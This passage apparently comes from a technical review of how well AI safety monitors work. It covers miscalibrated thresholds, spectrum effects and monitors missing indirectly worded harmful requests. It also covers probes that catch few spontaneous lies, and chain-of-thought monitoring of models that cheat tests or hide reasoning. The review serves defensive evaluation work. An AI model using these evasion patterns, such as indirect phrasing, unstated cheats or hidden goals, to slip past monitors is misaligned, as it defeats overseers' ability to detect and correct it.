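One attack family on Llama-2 was almost exactly like this. MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 on the family, but it caught only 11.4% of the attacks at a false-positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. Nearly nine in ten attacks scored in the narrow band between those two thresholds, which is above the scores of most harmless prompts. At the 1% false-positive budget, MTK caught none.

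Estimating recall from AUROC requires an assumption about how the scores are distributed. If the scores for bad and harmless cases both followed bell curves with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.942 would mean a recall of about 72% at a 5% false-positive rate. For this family, that estimate would be 60 percentage points too high.

The monitor with the higher AUROC can therefore be the worse choice. Gao retrained a monitor to do well at false-positive rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but with a 10% false-positive budget, its recall rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and its false-positive rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. The experiment was exploratory, and a version aimed at a 5% budget had lower recall than the original (57.4%, down from 71.9%).

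### Updating the monitored model

A probe's scores can change when the company updates the monitored model, even if users keep sending the same prompts. The probe reads the model's activations, and further training alters them. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured the effect of updating the model without changing the probe or its threshold. They trained probes to recognise harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones, and then replaced the model with a later public version. They made 18 comparisons across 16 updates.

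The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by more than half in one. The largest increase, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came when the basic version of Mistral-7B was replaced with the version trained to follow instructions. In the million-session example from the previous section, that would mean about 151,000 false alarms a day instead of 10,000. AUROC fell by only 0.0058, from 0.9170 to 0.9112, and changed by no more than that in any other comparison.

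AUROC barely changed because it depends only on the order of the scores. If an update adds the same amount to every score, each bad case still outscores the same harmless cases, but more harmless cases reach the old threshold. If the harmless scores follow a bell curve, a threshold with a 1% false-positive rate is 2.33 standard deviations above their average. Raising every score by one standard deviation then brings 9.2% of harmless cases to the threshold, and raising them by about 1.3 brings 15%.

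The same rise of one standard deviation would take a 5% false-positive rate to 26%, which is about five times higher, compared with nine times for a 1% rate. Stricter thresholds should therefore lead to larger proportional increases, and Shire and Kim's results fit this. The rate at least doubled in five of their 18 comparisons with thresholds set for 5%, half as many as with thresholds set for 1%.

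Real updates change the spread of the scores as well as their average. In a preregistered test, Shire and Kim estimated the change in the false-positive rate using only the new average and spread of the harmless scores. Their estimate was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 57 of 63 cases, compared with 46 when they used the average alone.

Recall rises and falls with the false-positive rate. In the Mistral comparison, recall rose from 39.6% to 79.1% because the scores of harmful prompts had also risen. Between the first and second versions of Mistral's instruction-following model, the false-positive rate fell by about 95% and recall dropped from 73.8% to 36.5%, while AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. An operator would probably notice a large increase in false alarms but could mistake a drop in alerts for an improvement.

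Safety training may be especially disruptive for probes that detect harm. Shire and Kim fine-tuned the base Mistral model on different datasets. After 25 steps on a safety dataset, the false-positive rate at the worst-affected layer was 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times after 25 steps on general instructions.

The operator can fix this by keeping the harmless prompts used for the original threshold, running them through the updated model and taking the quantile again. The prompts already have labels, so nobody has to review new ones. In the nine comparisons where Shire and Kim tested this, the average false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. In the Mistral comparison, recall at the new threshold was 35.1%, a little lower than before the update.

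An operator without stored prompts might instead choose a new threshold that flags the same share of live traffic as before the update. This method fails if the base rate changes at the same time. When Shire and Kim increased the share of harmful prompts from 1% to 5%, the extra harmful prompts filled more of the fixed quota of flags, which raised the threshold. On one of their two datasets, recall fell to between 20.5% and 22.9%.

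These experiments assume that someone changes the model without adjusting the probe. A company that controls both can recalibrate the probe before each release, and the results suggest that it should. But recalibrating on stored prompts restores the false-positive rate only for traffic like those prompts, so using a curated collection would bring back the problem Tehabsim and colleagues found.

### What risk control guarantees

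Risk control is a family of statistical methods for choosing a threshold with a guarantee on the error rate. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) apply two of these methods to monitors that score an answer repeatedly as a model writes it and raise an alarm the first time a score crosses the threshold. They count false alarms per complete answer, so the rate includes the extra false alarms that repeated checks cause.

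The first method, conformal risk control, gives a guarantee on average. With n harmless calibration cases and a budget ε, it picks the loosest threshold for which

(number of calibration cases flagged + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

With 1,000 harmless calibration cases and a 1% false-positive budget, the threshold may flag nine of them. If a new harmless case comes from the same source, it is equally likely to land in any of the 1,001 places when all the scores are sorted. It causes a false alarm only if it lands in the top ten, which has a probability of 10 / 1,001, or just under 1%. This threshold is practically the same as the ordinary quantile, because counting the new case matters mainly when there are few calibration cases. With 50 harmless cases, even a threshold that flags none of them gives 1 / 51, or about 2%, so no finite threshold can guarantee a rate of 1% or less.

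"On average" means averaged over all the calibration sets the operator might have collected. The set they did collect could still give a threshold with a true false-positive rate of 1.7%. Schirmer and colleagues' second method gives a guarantee that holds with a chosen confidence, such as 95%, by replacing the observed false-positive rate with a cautious upper estimate. With 1,000 calibration cases, a 1% budget and 95% confidence, an exact binomial calculation allows the threshold to flag at most four of those cases. The true false-positive rate will then usually be well below the budget, and the monitor will catch fewer bad cases than it would with a threshold that used the full budget.

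Both guarantees require the calibration and deployment cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Cases collected before launch therefore must not differ systematically from those that come afterwards. When Schirmer and colleagues calibrated and tested on the same datasets, their two methods kept false alarms within the chosen limits for both mathematical errors and harmful conversations.

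The guarantee on false alarms does not cover recall. In the harmful-content tests, recall was close to 100% on one dataset, where the monitor had been trained for that task, but stayed below 80% on another. Schirmer and colleagues can instead guarantee a limit on missed bad cases, but the false-positive rate may then be high. That version also needs labelled bad cases that are exchangeable with future ones, and attackers have a strong incentive to make theirs different.

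In Gao's experiments with AI agents, a false-alarm guarantee failed on new tasks. Gao used 100 groups of harmless task attempts to set a threshold that would keep the false-positive rate within a 10% budget. The 95% upper limit on that rate was 8.9%. On the new tasks, the monitor raised false alarms in 14 of 75 groups, or 18.7%. The mathematics was correct, but the guarantee depended on the old and new tasks being exchangeable, and they were not. If they had been, a result that bad would have had a probability of about 0.2%.

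A guarantee on the false-positive rate across all traffic also allows the rate to be much higher on some parts of it. At the 5% setting, a monitor that read only the visible text had a false-positive rate of 2.7% overall but 14.3% on tasks in a simulated Slack workspace.

### After the traffic changes

Such failures are common when data shift. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026), conformal risk control exceeded its error limit in 14 of 16 tests that applied existing thresholds for accepting a model's output to new data. A method that kept learning from results and withheld any output it couldn't certify stayed within the limit in all 16, but it needed feedback on whether the withheld outputs were correct as well as the released ones. With feedback only on released outputs, no method can guarantee the limit under every possible shift unless it releases nothing.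 Guarantees are weaker for methods that require less. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) notes that guarantees for shifting data generally hold only in the long run or when the target is relaxed.

Even without labels, operators can look for signs of a shift. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) measured how far an agent's new data had moved from the calibration data, on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap. A fixed threshold exceeded its 2% error limit once the distance passed about 0.41, and the paper suggests recalibrating as the distance approaches such a point. In *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026), a system that normally returns a set of plausible answers returned an empty set for at least 96% of inputs after a severe shift. The guarantee includes no warning for when its assumption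 fails, but operators would easily notice that many empty sets.

For safety monitors, the share of sessions flagged is an even simpler sign, because nearly all traffic is harmless. If 1 session in 10,000 is bad, correct flags can make up at most 0.01% of sessions, so the share flagged is almost the same as the false-positive rate. An operator who set the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate and sees 5% of sessions flagged knows that something has changed. The cause could be more false positives or a wave of attacks, and reviewing a sample of flags would show which. An operator can learn almost nothing about recall from the share flagged, since it would fall by at most 0.01 percentage points if the monitor stopped catching bad sessions altogether.

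## Why monitors catch fewer bad cases when the cases are harder

Recall can also differ between testing and deployment, even if the threshold and the number of bad cases stay the same, because it depends on the case mix, meaning the proportions of easy and hard cases among the bad ones. A monitor may catch nearly every blunt request for help with a crime but miss most of the carefully worded ones, so its overall recall falls as the share of carefully worded requests grows.

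Diagnostic tests in medicine have the same problem. In 1978, the physicians David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein warned that a test could look good in a study of plainly ill and plainly healthy people, then do badly in ordinary practice, where many patients have early or mild disease. Researchers now use the term "spectrum effect" for a change in a test's recall or false-positive rate that results from a change in the mix of cases.

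A blood test for CEA, a protein linked to some cancers, can have low recall outside a clinic. For *Carcinoembryonic antigen in an unselected elderly population* (1975), Stevens, Mackay and Cullen tested stored blood from 956 elderly Australians and checked their health records for the next four years. The test had been positive in only 6 of the 24 people whose records showed a relevant cancer, a recall of 25%. Some of those cancers were probably tiny or absent when the blood was drawn, but a screening test is supposed to find cancers early.

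Catalog of Bias' *Spectrum bias* cites a review in which studies that compared severe cases with healthy people exaggerated accuracy more than any other design. They inflated the diagnostic odds ratio (the odds of a positive result in ill people divided by the odds in healthy people) by a factor of 4.9, but the size of the exaggeration is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 37). More recently, *Diagnostic value of combined serum CEA and CA19-9 in colorectal cancer* (2026) lists possible spectrum bias as a limitation, because some studies compared cancer patients with healthy people and others with patients who had benign bowel disease.

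### Recall as a weighted average

Many diseases have no sharp boundary. Doctors diagnose diabetes when fasting blood sugar is at least 7.0 mmol/L, for example, but people's true levels vary continuously on both sides of that threshold. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains that every measurement also has some error. A small error can give a person whose true level is 7.1 a normal result, while a person at 12 will almost certainly test positive. A test's recall therefore depends on how severe the patients' disease is, and the recall measured in a study is an average over the severities of its patients.

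The same is true of a monitor whose score rises with how overt the bad behaviour is. If a tester sorts the bad cases into difficulty levels, then

recall = sum over levels of (share of bad cases at that level × recall at that level)

Suppose a monitor catches 95% of overt bad cases and 40% of subtle ones. If 80% of the bad cases are overt, its recall is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 40% = 84%. With a harder mix, where only 20% are overt, its recall is 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 40% = 51%.

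The case mix can also change which monitor is better. A second monitor that catches 85% of overt cases and 70% of subtle ones has a recall of 82% on the easier mix, slightly worse than the monitor above. On the harder mix, its recall is 73%, compared with 51% for the other monitor. The two have equal recall when 75% of the bad cases are overt, so a benchmark with a higher share of overt cases would lead an operator who faces mostly subtle attacks to choose the wrong monitor.

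### Why recall can rise and fall with the base rate

In the precision formula, the base rate and recall are separate numbers, and textbooks often treat them that way too. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises readers to treat sensitivity and specificity as stable, though it adds that study design and population can make them vary with prevalence. Mathematically, recall doesn't have to change when the base rate does, but whatever changes the base rate often changes the case mix too.

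Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated shifting a whole population along a scale while keeping the definition of disease and the test's cutoff fixed. When the average moved up, more people had the disease, and those who had it were further above the cutoff on average. Recall therefore rose with prevalence. The false-positive rate also rose, because a larger share of healthy people were just below the cutoff. Over the range they simulated, recall and specificity each varied by about 30% and the likelihood ratios changed tenfold.

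In a second simulation, the ill and the healthy formed two separate groups with few people near the cutoff. When 20% of people were ill, recall was 98% and the false-positive rate was 1%. In the first simulation, the rates at the same prevalence were 85% and 5%, so the base rate alone doesn't determine recall.

The pattern is weaker and less regular in real tests. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which found a statistically significant link between prevalence and recall or specificity. When they were pooled, specificity fell by 0.1% to 0.5% for each percentage point that prevalence rose. Some tests show almost no link. In *Accuracy of Xpert Clostridium difficile assay*, a meta-analysis of a test for a gut infection, recall was 99% in studies where fewer than 15% of samples were positive and 97% in studies where 15% or more were.

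Recall can also change a lot when the base rate barely changes. In *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, Lunet, Peleteiro and colleagues (2009) had the same two pathologists look for the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* in stomach samples from patients in Portugal and Mozambique. A DNA test, which served as the reference label, found the infection in 98% of the Portuguese patients and 93% of the Mozambicans. The pathologists recognised 96.2% of the infections in Portugal but only 66.3% in Mozambique, where more of the infections they saw were mild.

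An AI company could lower both the base rate and the monitor's recall by improving its model. Take the earlier example of a million sessions a day, 100 of them bad, with 80 overt cases and 20 subtle ones. Suppose new safety training prevents nine in ten of the overt cases and none of the subtle ones. That leaves 8 overt and 20 subtle cases, of which the monitor above catches about 16. Its recall has dropped from 84% to 56%, although the product is safer and the monitor hasn't changed. If a wave of users copied a well-known jailbreak, both the base rate and recall would rise.

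### "Spectrum bias" and "spectrum effect"

Many medical researchers call this spectrum bias. Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer "spectrum effect", because a test's performance really varies between groups of patients and the variation need not come from a badly designed study. In the *Helicobacter* study, for example, the two countries' infections seem to have differed in severity.

Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, call any difference in recall or false-positive rate between groups a spectrum effect. They call it a spectrum bias if the likelihood ratios differ too, because anyone who uses the average figures will then calculate the wrong probability of disease. They studied smear tests for cervical cancer and its precursors in 1,781 women, some screened routinely and others referred to a clinic after an abnormal result.

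| Setting and reading | Recall | False-positive rate | Likelihood ratio of a positive test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Screening, routine reading | 70% | 6% | 12.3 |
| Referral clinic, routine reading | 93% | 40% | 2.3 |
| Screening, blind reading | 75% | 8% | 9.0 |
| Referral clinic, blind reading | 89% | 23% | 3.9 |

The test caught more disease in the referral clinic, but a positive result there was much weaker evidence of disease. Part of the gap in recall existed because pathologists could know a woman's history during routine reading. When they read the slides without that information, the gap fell from 23 percentage points to 14. A comparison between settings can therefore confuse the effect of harder cases with the effect of using the test differently.

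Correcting only for the base rate can mislead someone choosing a test or a monitor. Usher-Smith and colleagues imagine a doctor who finds two studies of a test for bacterial infection. One compared hospital patients known to have infections with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, and reported 97% recall and a 3% false-positive rate. The other tested the general population and reported 72% and 8%. If 10% of the doctor's patients are infected, the first study implies a precision of 78% and the second 50%. The doctor would get the wrong answer from the first study despite using the correct base rate.

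### Blunt and indirect requests

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) gives the most detailed evidence of a spectrum effect in AI monitors. Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks and had a language model write each one at three levels of explicitness. The blunt version states the harmful aim outright, the direct version states it in neutral words, and the indirect version only implies it. Two language-model judges checked that the versions asked for the same thing.

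Karne then ran seven monitors on all three versions, with each monitor's threshold set to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from real chatbot users. Four were language models that read the text. The other three used the activations of the monitored model, Gemma-4-31B. Two of these were probes. The third, Latent Guard, compared a prompt's activations with those of known harmful and harmless prompts. Karne also sent each version to Gemma eight times and counted it as answered if Gemma complied at least once.

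| Monitor | Blunt, recall | Direct, recall | Indirect, recall | Indirect and refused, recall | Indirect and answered, recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 3 | 94% | 77% | 15% | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 99% | 89% | 40% | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 99% | 88% | 54% | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 76% | 74% | 59% | 63% | 55% |
| Linear probe | 94% | 79% | 43% | 67% | 21% |
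| Attention probe | 99% | 94% | 45% | 71% | 22% |
| Latent Guard | 87% | 72% | 44% | 66% | 24% |

Every monitor caught fewer requests as the wording became less explicit. The benchmarks would have hidden most of this drop, because 335 of the original requests were blunt, 298 were direct and only 14 were indirect. Applying the weighted-recall formula to that mix gives Llama Guard 3 a recall of about 84%, compared with 15% on indirect requests. The same calculation puts gpt-oss-safeguard last of the seven monitors, at about 75%, although it was the best on indirect requests. These estimates are rough because they assume that the requests originally written at each level are typical of that level.

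A monitor adds little by catching a request that Gemma would have refused anyway. Gemma answered 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. Among the indirect requests, the monitors caught the ones Gemma refused 1.1 to 6.4 times as often as the ones it answered. If the three versions were equally common in real traffic, Llama Guard 3 would flag 62% of all requests but only about 11% of the ones Gemma answered, because 80% of the answered requests would be indirect.

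The attention probe's AUROC was 0.92 on indirect requests, so AUROC was again a poor indicator of the problem. Loosening the threshold helped some monitors much more than others. Gemma refused 344 requests when they were worded bluntly but answered softer versions of them. At a 1% false-positive rate, WildGuard missed 177 of these and Llama Guard 3 missed 321. At a 10% rate, which would produce far too many false alarms for most services, they still missed 39 and 272, respectively.

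As with the detectors in the previous section, the thresholds flagged too many harmless prompts from a second collection of real conversations. When Karne raised the thresholds to bring the share of harmless prompts flagged back to 1%, Qwen3Guard missed 330 of these 344 requests, up from 245.

### Is wording really the cause?

Gemma's answers to most of the indirect requests were harmful, which suggests that these weren't just milder requests that Gemma was right to answer and the monitors were right to let through. Karne graded the answers against the original requests. Two automated graders agreed that at least one answer was harmful for 297 of the 344 requests, and two people who each read 200 of the answers rated nearly all of them harmful. Still, innocent people probably phrase things indirectly more often than bluntly, so a monitor that reads only the request has some reason to give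 the indirect version a lower score.

The comparison between refused and answered requests is weaker evidence about wording, because the two groups contain different requests. Gemma might answer the less serious ones, which the monitors might also be less likely to flag. Karne repeated the comparison within eight categories of harm, such as fraud and violence. In every category, the pooled catch rate of the four text monitors was 1.13 to 1.88 times as high for refused requests as for answered ones. Differences between categories are therefore unlikely to explain the gap, but severity could still vary within each category.

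In a further experiment, Karne changed Qwen3Guard's activations without changing the text. Karne calculated the average difference in activations between blunt and indirect versions of a request, then added it to the activations for other indirect requests that Gemma had answered. The share of these requests that were flagged rose from 26% to 100%. A random change of the same size had no effect, but a change calculated entirely from harmless requests raised the share to 96%. At least in this monitor, something associated with blunt wording is enough to trigger a flag, whether or not the request is harmful.

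### Why the monitors miss the same requests

A second monitor catches fewer of the first one's misses when both find the same kind of case hard. Suppose two monitors each catch 95% of overt cases and 40% of subtle ones, with equal numbers of each. Each monitor then misses 32.5% of bad cases. If their misses were unrelated across all cases, both would miss only 10.6%. But if their misses are unrelated only within each difficulty level, both miss 0.25% of the overt cases and 36% of the subtle ones, or about 18% overall.

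Karne tested every pair of the seven monitors on the 344 requests that Gemma answered only in softer wording. In 15 of the 21 pairs, the two monitors missed the same requests more often than if their misses were unrelated. The best single monitor missed 153 requests. When each pair shared the 1% false-positive budget and a flag from either monitor counted, no pair missed fewer, and all seven together missed 184.

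The shared budget seems to matter more here than the extra overlap in the monitors' misses. Two monitors that share a budget both need stricter thresholds, so each catches less. Karne calculated that if their misses were unrelated, the best pair would miss 149 of these hard requests, only four fewer than the 153 missed by one monitor alone. The pair actually missed 163.

### Retraining and its costs

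Karne next tried to make Qwen3Guard less dependent on wording, using 450 of the requests for training and keeping 197 for testing. After each round of training, Karne reset the threshold to give a 1% false-positive rate on ordinary prompts. The table shows recall on the held-out indirect requests that Gemma answered, false-positive rates on two kinds of harmless prompt, and average recall on 24 other benchmarks.

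| Training data | Recall, indirect and answered | False-positive rate, indirect wording | False-positive rate, harm-related words | Recall, other benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No retraining | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful requests in all three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
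| The same, plus harmless requests with harm-related words | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

Training on harmful requests in all three wordings almost eliminated the misses, but the monitor also began to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm. Including harmless requests in the same three wordings fixed most of that. The monitor still flagged more harmless prompts when they contained words associated with harm, as in a question about killing a computer process. The last version reduced those false alarms by adding harmless examples with such words and penalising changes to the scores of harmless prompts, but it caught 23% of requests that used persuasion, compared with 36% for the previous version.

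Karne also tried the more obvious remedy of adding harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, taking 1,350 from an existing benchmark and training the monitor on them along with the harmful and harmless requests in three wordings. Recall on the 24 other benchmarks fell from 55% back to 44%. The added prompts are mostly indirect, so the monitor seems to have learned that indirect prompts on sensitive subjects are safe.

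### Differences between kinds of misbehaviour

Wording is only one source of difficulty. Yang and colleagues divided *AutoMonitor-Bench* into three categories that they expected to be increasingly hard to detect. The first is open violations of safety rules or permissions. The second is sycophancy and bias, where a misleading cue sways the model. The third is specification gaming, where a model exploits flaws in how its work is judged. Each cell below gives recall followed by the false-positive rate for a prompted judge that answered without quoting evidence.

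| Monitor | Open violations | Sycophancy and bias | Specification gaming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51% / 29% | 71% / 25% | 82% / 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 99% / 47% | 67% / 21% | 90% / 65% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 94% / 40% | 76% / 18% | 79% / 55% |
| Qwen3-14B | 86% / 52% | 51% / 14% | 62% / 47% |

Recall doesn't follow the expected order for any of these monitors, and for GPT-4o-mini it goes in the opposite direction. But the monitors also flagged harmless answers much more often in some categories than in others. DeepSeek-V3 caught 90% of specification gaming while flagging 65% of the harmless answers to the same requests. Subtracting the false-positive rate from recall roughly corrects for this. Specification gaming is then the hardest category for every monitor except GPT-4o-mini, with recall only 15 to 25 percentage points above the false-positive rate. Comparing recall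 between difficulty levels can be misleading unless the false-positive rate is about the same at each level.

Difficulty also depends on what a monitor was trained on. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, trained a monitor on ordinary harmful and harmless conversations but excluded seven kinds of misbehaviour. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations like those in its training data. Its recall on the seven excluded kinds averaged 31%, ranging from 83% for answers aimed at controlling the user to 0% for insecure code.

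But insecure code isn't always hard to detect. Yang and colleagues tested a small model on code from the same source. It missed 59% of the insecure code before they trained it on similar examples. After training, it missed none and had a false-positive rate of 3% on that kind of code. However, the training also raised its miss rate for specification gaming in code from 49% to 86%. Training a monitor on cases that are easy to collect can therefore produce an excellent benchmark result while lowering recall on cases that are hard to collect.

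Feng and colleagues raised the average on the seven unfamiliar kinds from 31% to 39% by adding detectors that flag unusual text and activations. The combined monitor also flagged 98% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili. Adding 20 of those conversations to the activation detector's data cut that rate to 7.6% for a similar combination.

### Instructed and spontaneous deception

Researchers who need examples of deception often instruct a model to lie. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, trained probes to detect deceptive answers from Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The probes' AUROCs were 0.94 for the smaller model and 0.98 for the larger. Most of the deceptive answers came from models told to deceive, but 271 of the smaller model's 2,979 and 122 of the larger model's 2,928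 were spontaneous.

The probes flagged only 9% of the smaller model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the larger model's. The researchers also compared the probes' scores for each deceptive answer and a truthful answer to the same question. The deceptive answer scored higher 90% to 100% of the time for instructed lies, but 53% to 72% of the time for spontaneous lies, depending on the model and the training data. Random guessing would pick the deceptive answer 50% of the time.

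The overall AUROC can be high because AUROC, like recall, is a weighted average over the bad cases. Only 4% of the larger model's lies were spontaneous. A probe that ranked every instructed lie correctly and guessed on the spontaneous ones would get 0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.98, which matches the published figure. A user who worried only about spontaneous lies would therefore learn almost nothing from the overall figure.

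Some of the missed lies may be borderline cases. Hollinsworth and colleagues describe them as subtle, relying on omissions, euphemisms and selective framing, and note that several reveal the damaging fact almost as clearly as the truthful answer does. The reference labels are also less reliable for such cases. A language-model judge labelled 23.5% of the smaller model's answers deceptive under one set of instructions and 30.0% under another. A human reviewer considered 9 of the 27 answers on which the labels differed deceptive, 11 truthful and 7 ambiguous.

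Wrong labels probably don't explain most of the gap. Even if a third of the smaller model's spontaneous lies were mislabeled truthful answers, and the probe flagged none of those, its recall on the remaining lies would be only about 14%.

In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) compared the patterns that the two kinds of deception produce in the activations of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The patterns were partly similar, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Classifiers trained on spontaneous deception worked better on instructed deception than classifiers trained on instructed deception did on spontaneous deception. Training on spontaneous deception, the harder kind, may therefore be a better use of scarce examples, though Luikham tested only one model.

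Probes can also do fairly well on lies nobody requested in the prompt. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested a probe on eight models trained to have hidden goals and to deny them. AUROC was 0.63 for a model trained to underperform in mathematics and 0.91 for one trained to invent citations. When something in the conversation triggered the hidden behaviour just before the denial, the figures rose to 0.93 and 0.99. The same denial can therefore be hard or easy to detect, depending on what came before it.

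### How to measure difficulty

To use the weighted-recall formula, a tester has to sort bad cases by difficulty without using the monitor's own results. If "hard" means "missed by this monitor", recall on hard cases is 0% by definition. (How hard the monitored model finds its own task is a separate matter.)

A less obvious version of this circularity affects the *Helicobacter* study. Lunet and colleagues measured an infection's severity by the density of bacteria that pathologists saw on the same slides they used to detect it, so missed infections had no density rating. Mild infections made up 20.6% of those found in Mozambique and 5.0% in Portugal, which fits the explanation that milder infections lowered recall. But the share of mild infections among the missed ones, which matters most, is unknown.

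Elie and Coste had a better measure because every woman in their study was also tested for the virus that causes cervical cancer. The smear test caught 95% of disease in women who had the virus and 64% in women who didn't. Of the 355 women with disease, 282 had the virus, so overall recall was about 89%. Recall would probably be lower at a clinic where a smaller share of the women with disease had the virus.

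Human ratings can provide a similar outside measure for AI monitors. Two people ranked the requests in 100 of Karne's sets of three by how explicit they were, without knowing which version was which. They picked the indirect version as the least explicit 88% and 83% of the time, but got the whole order right only 38% and 33% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. The distinction between indirect and direct requests is therefore fairly reliable, but the one between direct and blunt requests is not. Human ratings may also not reflect how hard a request is for a monitor, since a person can easily spot a meaning that a classifier misses.

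Another approach is to build difficulty into the cases, as Karne did by rewriting each request. The subject stays the same across versions, but other properties may change along with the intended one. Karne's indirect requests had a median length of 46 tokens, compared with 20 for the direct ones and 32 for the blunt ones. Some cases also can't be made harder this way. Karne dropped 67 of 714 requests, including some that the model refused to rewrite and some for which it couldn't produce clearly different versions. Yang and colleagues' categories show that the intended order of difficulty may also be wrong for a particular monitor.

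A tester with several monitors can also rate how hard each case is by counting how many monitors miss it, excluding the one being evaluated and setting all thresholds to the same false-positive rate. To evaluate WildGuard on Karne's requests, for example, the tester would count misses among the other six. This takes little effort and measures difficulty by monitors' actual misses, but monitors with similar training may miss the same cases. Karne built both probes and Latent Guard from the same collection of prompts, so a case that all three miss may not be hard for a different kind of monitor. A harmless case wrongly labelled as bad will also look extremely hard when every monitor correctly doesn't flag it.

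Another possible measure of difficulty is whether the monitored model refuses the request. This measure is useful because it identifies the requests where a monitor is most needed, which are those the model doesn't refuse. It is more independent of monitors that read only text than of probes, because probes read the activations of the same model that decides whether to refuse.

Even with good difficulty levels, an operator needs to know how common each level is in deployment, and the cases a monitor catches overrepresent the easier levels. Suppose half of all bad cases are overt and half are subtle, and the monitor catches 95% of the overt cases and 40% of the subtle ones. Of 100 bad cases, it flags 47.5 overt and 20 subtle ones on average, so about 70% of the cases that reviewers confirm are overt. An operator who took that as the true mix would estimate recall at 79%, when it is 67.5%.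 Dividing the number of confirmed cases at each level by the recall at that level recovers the true mix: 47.5 / 0.95 = 50 and 20 / 0.40 = 50. This correction is very imprecise when recall at a level is close to zero, and impossible when the monitor catches none of the cases at that level.

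## How the difficulty of the monitored model's task changes what can be seen

A task can be hard for the monitored model to do, such as fixing a bug that involves a dozen files, or hard for the monitor to judge. The two kinds of difficulty don't always go together, since a carefully worded request for help with a crime can be hard to judge but easy for the model to answer.

Hard tasks help a monitor in one way, because they make the model write out more of its reasoning. But they make transcripts longer, produce work that the monitor can't check, and lead to honest failures that resemble cheating. They also change how often the model cheats.

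### Why hard tasks might help

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why a model's written reasoning might reveal misbehaviour. The model may be unable to do the task without writing out its steps (necessity), or it may tend to write them out even when it doesn't need to (propensity).

The necessity argument rests on the design of transformers, which nearly all leading language models use. A transformer produces each token by passing information through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many computational steps it can do in sequence. To do a longer sequence, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back in at the first layer, so the text serves as working memory.

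The propensity to reason in writing is less dependable than the necessity, because a model might lose the habit in training or suppress it if it learns that someone is watching. Korbak and colleagues think many of the most severe risks, such as a model secretly copying itself out of a company's servers, would probably require written reasoning. But necessity guarantees only that some of the reasoning is in the text, and the incriminating part may be missing. Some harmful actions also need little reasoning.

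*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) provides some support for the argument. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues gave five models very hard questions, kept only the correct answers and had a language model grade the reasoning. The reasoning averaged 97% to 99.9% of the maximum score for readability and 95% to 99% for completeness (whether it contained every step a person would need to reach the answer). However, the models had no reason to hide anything, and even a complete derivation can leave out something that influenced it.

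### What necessary reasoning leaves out

A model may need written reasoning to reach its answer but not to carry out the behaviour the monitor is looking for. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes four levels of necessity, using examples of a model that cheats on a coding task.

- **Level 0:** The model may not need written reasoning at all. The task is simple and so is the cheat, such as a program that just returns the outputs the tests expect.
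- **Level 1:** The model needs written reasoning to reach its answer. It might have to work through a complex task to find out that it can't solve it, then use the same simple cheat without writing anything about it.
- **Level 2:** The model also needs the reasoning to process whatever the monitor is looking for, but this processing may be spread thinly. The option of cheating affects the reasoning at several points, and no passage is devoted to it.
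- **Level 3.m:** The model must spend at least m consecutive steps of computation, each producing one token, mainly on what the monitor is looking for. A complicated cheat that takes planning would be at this level.

They tested the first three levels on harmless tasks, including a medical one in which the model Qwen3-8B read patients' records and chose among ten thyroid conditions. Each record had 22 attributes, such as age, sex and laboratory values. The researchers deleted one attribute at a time and measured how much less often the model gave the correct diagnosis. This gives a lower bound on the attribute's influence:

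minimum share of correct answers influenced = (rate correct with it − rate correct without it) / rate correct with it

For example, if the model is right 50% of the time with an attribute and 40% without it, the attribute influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers. To make sure the reasoning was necessary, the researchers looked at cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without reasoning.

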